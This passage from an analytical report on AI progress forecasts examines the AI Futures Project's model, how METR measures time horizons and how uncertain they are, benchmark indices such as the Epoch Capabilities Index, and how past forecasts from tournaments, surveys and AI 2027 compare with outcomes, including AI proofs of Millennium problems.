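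Mowshowitz thinks SAR has somewhat less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027. He also thinks people who changed their forecasts sharply after METR's report should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described similar acceleration. He attributes part of the November shift to forecasters' earlier caution about the companies' claims rather than to a sudden change in the pace of research.

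### The condition that nobody slows down

Until August 2026, the project had not settled whether its dates allowed for a slowdown. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but some authors assumed they didn't. The August update made all its forecasts conditional on progress "going as fast as is technically feasible". Part of any change between the April and August medians may therefore come from the new condition.

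The November condition, "no substantial deliberate slowdown", is slightly different. A recession that cut spending on chips would keep progress from being as fast as is technically feasible, but it would not be a deliberate slowdown. Other forecasters use other wordings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year "absent any slowing down", a condition that also excludes accidental slowdowns.

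The condition could easily fail. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Anyone using the project's dates to plan therefore needs a separate estimate of how likely a slowdown is and how long it would last.

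### Criticisms of the model

The model's dates depend heavily on the shape of the time-horizon curve. In December 2025, replacing Kokotajlo's superexponential trend with an exponential one moved AC from 2029 to 2034. Combining the exponential trend with the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent data brought it to 2030. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog made the more basic objection that task length is only one possible scale for ability, and that a different scale could turn the same data into a straight line, so we may learn little about AI from the curve's shape.

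The forecasters accept much of this. They let users of the model choose an exponential curve, and by August they said time horizon had "huge weaknesses". They prefer uplift partly because its trend should stay closer to exponential, and because the level of uplift that corresponds to AC is clearer. Switching to uplift is an improvement, but it replaces a quantity that METR measures with one that depends largely on what employees say about their own productivity.

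Critics also object that the inputs are mostly judgement. The project agrees that only some rest on data and calls the rest "intuitive guesses", but replies that publishing the model at least makes those guesses public.

The model's complexity can make its guesses look like independent evidence. In August, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods all gave him similar dates for AC. But he had chosen the inputs for all three methods, which also share forecasts of computing power. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the authors may have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing the inputs.

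One check is whether a simpler model gives similar dates. In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa published one with only eight inputs, which predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. That was broadly in line with Lifland's forecasts at the time, so the larger model's dates probably did not depend on its extra detail. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes Kwa's model as a simplified version of the project's model, so an error in their shared assumptions would affect both.

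### A much later forecast

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast discussion between Erdil and Kokotajlo, traces their disagreement mainly to what happens once AI automates AI research. Kokotajlo thinks progress will then more likely than not accelerate a great deal. Erdil doubts that better AI researchers could keep making large advances with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. He gives such a software-only feedback loop a 10–20% chance of happening within three years, because he doesn't think the evidence justifies more.

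Erdil's forecast combines a small chance of very fast progress, which his 2040 median alone does not show, with a large chance of a much longer wait. It is therefore not simply a slower version of Kokotajlo's. Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. If that would also bring full automation, his median leaves about 30% for the years from 2029 to 2040 and 50% for later.

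Kokotajlo puts the chance of the same explosion before 2029 at more than 50%. If his figure is 60%, he considers an explosion by then three times as likely as Erdil does, while Erdil considers its absence twice as likely as Kokotajlo does. Either outcome would be only weak evidence about which of them is the better forecaster.

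## Thin and changing data on AI progress

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about where AI research is heading, but both have the same short record of past progress to work from. The best-known part of that record is METR's series of time horizons, which starts in 2019 and includes little more than a dozen record-setting models since 2023.

Extending this series to a future date is uncertain because the measurements are noisy, more than one trend fits them, and a horizon measured on test tasks may not track progress toward the milestone in the forecast. Published intervals usually account for only part of the measurement noise.

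### From timed tasks to a horizon

For most of 2026, METR used a set of 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest between 20 and 30 hours. METR times paid professionals doing each task and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For tasks without a successful attempt, a researcher estimates the time.

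Each AI system then typically makes eight attempts at every task, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), and each attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a curve to each system's results separately:

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives a success probability of one half when t equals h. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

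For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, h was about 12 hours and β about 0.6, which puts the 80% horizon at roughly 1.2 hours. The curve is shallow, so doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure only about 1.5 times. Even for a 30-hour task, longer than any in the set, the curve predicts a 37% chance of success. METR therefore had no tasks long enough that the model would almost always fail.

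A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, not to how long the system works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The system's odds of success also vary across 12-hour tasks rather than being even on each one. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed another third.

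### What the confidence interval covers

METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes much of this width to the shortage of very long tasks. The low end is close to METR's estimate of about five hours for the previous model, Opus 4.5. But both models attempted the same tasks, so an unlucky choice of tasks would have affected both estimates, and Opus 4.6's lead is more certain than its interval suggests.

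METR calculates the interval by repeatedly drawing a new sample from its tasks, in which some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time, it also redraws the attempts, refits the curve, and recalculates the horizon. The interval therefore reflects chance in which tasks METR included and in how each attempt went. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in both directions.

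Errors in the human times are not included. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. The times for the longest tasks are probably too high more often than not, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40%, though METR stresses how uncertain the correction is.

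*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in human completion times throughout the calculation, which widened the intervals by 14%. This assumes the errors are random. Nathan Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small, biased sample of its own peers, and says it has been less open about this than about its unrealistic tasks. ErnestScribbler found that if the people timed were unusually fast or slow by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times would hardly change, and they moved by less than 10% in every variation tried. No one has yet tested whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the trend wrong as well as the levels.

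The interval also assumes that the curve has a particular shape, which can have odd effects. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very short tasks. When METR recalculated its horizons as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve became steeper without those failures. Its 80% horizon almost doubled. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. These results mostly stay inside the published intervals, but the intervals are so wide that only a very large change would fall outside them.

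### When models outgrow the tasks

METR can find a model's limit only if the model fails a good share of the longer tasks. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so METR could tell that it was better than its predecessors but not by how much. Timothy B. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be real or a statistical artefact.

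METR had already tried to raise the upper limit of what its tests could measure. In January 2026, it replaced its original task set with a larger one and remeasured 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the results, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Original set | Revised set |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, timed on people | 6 | 5 |
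| 50% horizon, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours (1.8 to 21.1) | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12.2) |
| 50% horizon, GPT-5 | 2.3 hours (1.1 to 4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0 to 8.0) |
| 50% horizon, GPT-4 of November 2023 | 8.5 minutes (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 minutes (1.6 to 7.5) |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |

The extra tasks narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5 but also changed the trend. Estimates fell for old models and rose for recent ones, so progress since 2023 looked about 20% faster, although the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The new doubling time lies within the old interval, but METR points out that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval describes how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and these two sets overlap heavily.

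In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models by making the curves too shallow. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The model's 80% horizon was 3.1 hours, still well within the range of the task set.

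METR published its next revision on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These tasks make it possible to measure somewhat more capable models, but very long tasks take people weeks to complete, so timing several professionals on each one is expensive. The old set already relied on guesses of how long people would take for 26 of its 31 longest tasks.

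### What a short series does to a date

Forecasters often extend the trend to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Reaching that from 3.1 hours takes 5.75 doublings (log₂(167/3.1)), which would take about 40 months at seven months per doubling, or 23 months at four. The next table uses the rates that METR published with its revised task set. METR calculated these rates for 50% horizons but expects 80% horizons to follow a similar trend.

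| Models included | Doubling time | Time from 3.1 to 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 37 months | June 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 25 months | May 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 months | September 2027 |

Changing where the trend begins moves the date by 20 months. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, gives a range of 20 to 30 months, a spread of only 10 months. A forecaster who reported only that interval would omit the larger uncertainty, which comes from choosing where the trend begins.

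An error in the estimate of today's horizon matters much less. If the true 80% horizon in May was half of METR's estimate, the milestone would come one doubling later, about four months at the middle rate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the same model's 80% horizon at 4 hours instead of 3.1, which would bring the date forward by seven weeks.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

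The three dates differ because the doubling time is shorter in the more recent data. If the pace of progress changed in 2024, the older models are a poor guide to the future. If it didn't, leaving them out discards most of a very short series.

To detect a break in a trend, an analyst can compare how well a single line and a line with a bend fit the data. The bent line will always fit at least as well because it has more freedom, so a fair test is which line better predicts new points. Suppose the best kitchen robot on the market could do 10 standard chores in the first year, then 11, 12, 13 and 15 in the next four. A single line through all five years predicts 15.8 chores for the sixth, while a line that bends in the fourth year predicts 17. The bent line predicts better if the next robot does 17 chores, but the single line does if the robot does 16, so the result of the test depends on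 one robot.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this kind of test to four measures of AI progress. The researchers compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the earliest data, sometimes only four or five points, and measured its errors over the following six months. They then added one more point and repeated the process.

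A pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer), fit three of the four measures best, and clearly better than a single straight line. Those three were METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems on which models get five attempts and no tools, showed no acceleration, but only about a year of its data predates reasoning models.

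The researchers also checked how easily their rankings changed by dropping one observation at a time. They counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials, and several curves that bend upwards qualified on each measure. The evidence that something changed is therefore good, but it does not establish the new rate or whether that rate is still rising. The two-line curve also benefited from hindsight, which holding back data doesn't remove, since few people would have thought to divide the models there before seeing how well reasoning models did.

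The choice of curve matters for forecasts because curves that fit the past about equally well give predictions that soon diverge. Two straight lines imply that the faster pace will continue unchanged, while a hyperbola implies that progress will keep accelerating. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies have been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and that progress will slow once this share is large.

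There is also some doubt about whether each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of tasks of each length from the results of 26 AI systems, without assuming this. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

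The best models crossed most of this easy stretch during 2024. GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, reached about 40 minutes in December. Part of that year's jump may therefore come from the scale. But the horizon then rose from 40 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours in 14 months, doubling about every three and a half months. Those doublings came in a range where extra length does make tasks harder, so Fithian's result casts more doubt on when the acceleration began than on whether it happened.

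### Percentages, saturation and joined indices

Most benchmarks report a percentage, which is even harder to turn into a trend than a time horizon. Scores can't exceed 100%, so progress appears to slow as models approach that limit, regardless of how fast their abilities are improving. Equal gains in score may also reflect unequal gains in ability. The last 10% of questions might be slightly harder than the rest, or they might require a kind of reasoning that no system yet has. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares this with a school test, where someone who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

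When a benchmark saturates, researchers replace it with a harder one, and scores start low again. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* observes that the two sets of scores can't simply be joined into a long-term trend. A 70% on the new test may represent more ability than a 95% on the old one.

The Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks through the models that have taken more than one of them. It assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between its ability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

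score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. Software finds the abilities, difficulties and values of α that best fit all the available scores.

Suppose three models have taken two tests, both with α equal to 1, and the old test's difficulty is set at 0.

| Model | Old test | New test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not taken | 0 |
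| B | 90% | 20% | 2.2 |
| C | Not taken | 70% | 4.4 |

Model B links the two tests. It is 2.2 units above the old one and 1.4 below the new one, so the new test is 3.6 units harder. Model C is 0.8 above the new test, or 4.4 above the old one. On the index, the steps from A to B and from B to C are the same size. On the old test alone, the first would have added 40 percentage points and the second only 9.

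This solves the problem of the ceiling, but the equal steps come from the assumed curve. Lewis notes that other curves can fit benchmark results just as well and would space the models differently. The choice of curve has little effect on the overall picture if every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, but there is little reason to think they do. Researchers also write new tests to separate the models current at the time. If AI progress slowed while new tests made finer distinctions between similar models, the index could keep rising steadily. Lewis suggests that a shared artefact of this sort may explain why both the index and METR's horizons seemed to accelerate in 2024, in which case the two don't corroborate each other.

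Time horizons have no ceiling in principle, and hours are easier to understand than index points. But hours aren't units of ability either. If they were, the increase from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 to 12 for Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it. That increase is a little more than one doubling, and many doublings came before it.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

The public series also lags behind the best systems, and it has gaps. METR says it can't evaluate every notable release. After the May update, its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a time horizon. Because the series is short, each missing model could affect the estimated trend.

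Unreleased models are a larger gap in the data. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR, for its November report on Anthropic, saw scores for three internal models that were stronger than anything on the market. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) The Indian Express reports that their training finished between July and October 2026. An outsider who extended the public trend that autumn would have started from too low a level of capability.

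Those three models also affect whether the trend appears to have broken. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that someone using only Anthropic's public models could argue for a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in pace. He thinks adding the internal models rules out that reading. Including them helped raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7x, in a document Anthropic published with an earlier model, to 1.9x in the report.

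In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user used an AI system to redraw METR's chart with several different trend lines. The user agrees that a jump alone doesn't explain the data, but finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well. A forecaster would extrapolate only the faster growth rate, since the jump happens once.

METR's full report to Anthropic was about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything, and it removed most of METR's reasoning for attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR was free to state which conclusions relied on the redacted material, so readers know which ones they have to take on trust.

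This makes disagreements about the cause hard to settle. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Both could be right, because spending also pays for staff and experiments. Anthropic's internal records would help to decide between them. The cause matters for forecasts because a speed-up caused by AI might reinforce itself, while one that depends on spending lasts only as long as spending keeps growing.

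### Test tasks and real work

A time horizon may not track the milestone in the forecast, even if the measurements are perfect and the trend is undisputed. The published ranges do not include this uncertainty.

| Published range | Choice of tasks and luck in attempts | Errors in human times | Choice of curve or trend | Match with the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's interval for one model's horizon | Yes | No | No | No |
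| METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 | Yes | No | No | No |
| ErnestScribbler's interval for one model's horizon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Epoch AI's set of best-performing curves | No | No | Yes | No |

METR's original tasks are tidier than most work. Software can score them automatically, none involve cooperating or competing with other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. The people METR timed had also never seen the projects before, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time.

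The November update included less tidy tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reaching a milestone such as the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher depends on this sort of judgement, which the older tasks hardly measured.

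Naam makes a more direct comparison using data from inside AI companies. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google, compared with hours on METR's tasks. He argues that the length of real-world tasks that agents can complete is growing far more slowly than the benchmark trend implies.

The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) support the first claim better than the second. Between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A METR-style curve drawn through each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is one doubling every five months, not much slower than METR's 131 days. The 80% horizon on the same curves hardly grew, from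 about 13 minutes to 16.

This calculation is rough, because it uses only two figures for each month and an 80% horizon far below the shortest of those tasks. But it suggests that agents were quickly getting better at long tasks while still failing many short ones, perhaps because some kinds of work are hard for them however short the task. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

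METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tests whether human time is a useful guide to difficulty. It excludes a benchmark if, for more than half of the models, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. In OpenAI's October figures, doubling the length multiplied the odds by about 1.6, so length does predict failure on real research tasks. The forecaster still has to decide which success rate the milestone requires. An employer who can check and repeat the work may need only 50%, but one who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs a much higher rate. On OpenAI's figures, agents could reach those two rates years apart.

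## How past forecasts compare with what happened

Many forecasts made from this short record can now be checked, and most of those about AI's abilities were too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026. He finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The results for individual sets of forecasts are more mixed.

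### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some of whom specialised in AI, forecast the best scores on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuaLITY (questions about long texts). They also forecast when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A Google DeepMind system reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 with 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

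The institute reviewed the tournament in September 2025. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to a result at least as good as the actual one.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuaLITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All eight benchmark figures are below 50%, and the superforecasters, who had the better record on other subjects, were further off than the experts on every question. No figure is absurd on its own, since events with a 10% chance do happen, and the experts were close to even odds on QuaLITY.

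### The 2025 AI Digest survey

AI Digest (2025) collected forecasts from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. They were unusually bullish; half expected HLMI by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes Epoch AI reports.

| Question | Level given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
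| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, three were too low and two were too high.

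The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, above the median forecast of those who had already answered. Later respondents gave much higher forecasts. If the survey had closed in mid-December, its FrontierMath forecast would have been one of its least accurate.

Out-of-date baselines account for part of the other errors. The survey gave 35% as the best Cybench score, although a model had already scored 45% in a US government test. Respondents expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that to the right baseline would have given a forecast of 72% and halved their error. Some also thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. The revenue baseline used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents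 expected revenue to double or triple within the year. Even tripling from the right baseline gives only $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and all three ratings rose. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so the question about it had no answer.

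Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate on one-year questions as those who expected it later, so accuracy on these questions gives little reason to trust someone's date for HLMI.

### LEAP's short-range forecasts

LEAP's panelists were much further off on programming. In the fourth round, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, they forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure just after the round closed, and Todd gives 53% as the best score by the end of 2025.

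The size of this miss is hard to judge because the set of hard problems then in use had only 15 problems, so the rise from 7% to 33% came from four problems. A comment on the institute's post points out that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two of which none of those models had solved.

Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most members. He forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score actually reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

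By May, Claude Mythos Preview had passed the public's median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, and had come within 18 minutes of the experts' median. Todd had forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought this was on track.

Forecasts of AI use and revenue were also too low, but by smaller margins. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

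### AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario gave figures for benchmarks, revenue and computing power at specific dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast each of these had moved compared with the scenario. Overall, they put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 they had more data, and their preliminary estimate was 75%.

| Prediction | Outcome |
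|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, as first graphed | 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| 80% time horizon, on a corrected curve | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

The time horizon appears twice because the original graph contained an error. Its growth was either a third slower than predicted or exactly on schedule, depending on which curve counts as the prediction. The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average over categories of prediction, which gives 58% to 66%. Treating every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

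AI 2027 depicts AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, by the same calculation, it would happen between roughly August 2027 and the end of 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By November, Kokotajlo thought the intelligence explosion would come in 2027 "after all", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

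A pace below 100% doesn't show that the team was too optimistic, because the scenario followed the dates its authors thought most likely rather than their median dates, which were later. The scenario eventually underestimated revenue. It had the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. It correctly predicted that the AI agents of 2025 would impress people but struggle to win many users. Todd counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

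### Mathematics

Forecasters' largest misses were in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and mathematicians had solved one by 2025. Several groups of forecasters estimated when AI would solve another.

| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | ESPAI respondents | Median of about 2054 for a problem of this kind |
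| 2025 | LEAP experts | 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 |
| Summer 2026 | Leading human and AI forecasters | 5% during 2026 |

The ESPAI date comes from Todd, LEAP's 60% from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the 20% from AIgazine, and the 5% from Astral Codex Ten. LEAP's question was easier to satisfy than the others because it also counted AI that "substantially" assisted in a solution.

LEAP's experts disagreed widely about AI's prospects on the Millennium problems. The top quarter gave a probability of at least 81% by 2040, and the bottom quarter gave 30% or less, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The optimists pointed to AI's Olympiad gold medals and its rising FrontierMath scores. Sceptics replied that a gifted teenager can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon using known techniques, whereas a mathematician can work on a Millennium problem for a whole career without result.

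AI then began to solve well-known open problems. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry, and in July an Anthropic mathematician announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports both results.

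On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it had solved a Millennium problem. The problem is whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down, and an internal AI system proved that they can. A smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can create a vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time, while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents worked at once to find the proof, and they finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the solution a milestone in the history of mathematics.

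The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was proved ten weeks later. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof he had developed with Claude. Two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed the next day that it is correct, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). Alpöge's method also proves the stronger generalised Riemann hypothesis. In October an OpenAI model had proved the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see proved in his lifetime. A week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035, according to the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

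LEAP's experts did not forecast 2026 specifically, but their answers imply a rough figure. Spreading a 20% chance by the end of 2030 evenly over the years from mid-2025 gives about 5% for the period up to September 2026. The same method gives about 12% for an expert who answered 81% by 2040, so what happened was unlikely even by the optimists' forecasts.

Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027. He explains that he did not expect AI to master FrontierMath so quickly, and had thought the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas was larger.

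People contributed to both results, which complicates the comparison slightly. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, set some groups of agents to prove the conjecture and others to disprove it, and passed useful ideas between groups. Alpöge set the direction of the Riemann proof, although he says he could not keep up with Claude near the end. Either result satisfies LEAP's wording. A question that required the prize to be awarded would still be open, because the Clay Institute has not decided how to apply rules it wrote before AI could do such work, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

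These results are much weaker evidence about milestones that cover all work, because software can check a proof but not a school timetable or a diplomatic strategy. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding. A forecaster who was wrong by 28 years about Millennium problems should doubt her date for HLMI, but she shouldn't simply subtract 28 years from it.

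### Forecasts that were about right or too fast

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. This was fairly easy to get right, since many people who predict large effects expect them later. It is too early to check the economists' growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029.

The leaders of AI companies have predicted milestones too early more often than other forecasters. AI Forecast Ledger, a site that tracks prominent public predictions, had settled five by September 2026, four of them as wrong. Three of the wrong predictions came from company leaders. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce that year. The fourth was the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's old prediction that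 AI would replace radiologists. The prediction about the Olympiad gold medal was correct. Because the site picks the "loudest" predictions, its record probably makes company leaders look worse than a complete list would.

Some of these missed forecasts were close. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product, said that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Amodei's prediction was nearly right for his own company, although it was wrong for the world's code. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders expect within six months takes six to 18 months. That same January, Amodei said that AI was six to 12 months from doing most software engineering from start to finish. If his 12-month upper estimate also tripled, the range would end in January 2029.

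### Whether the ranges covered the outcomes

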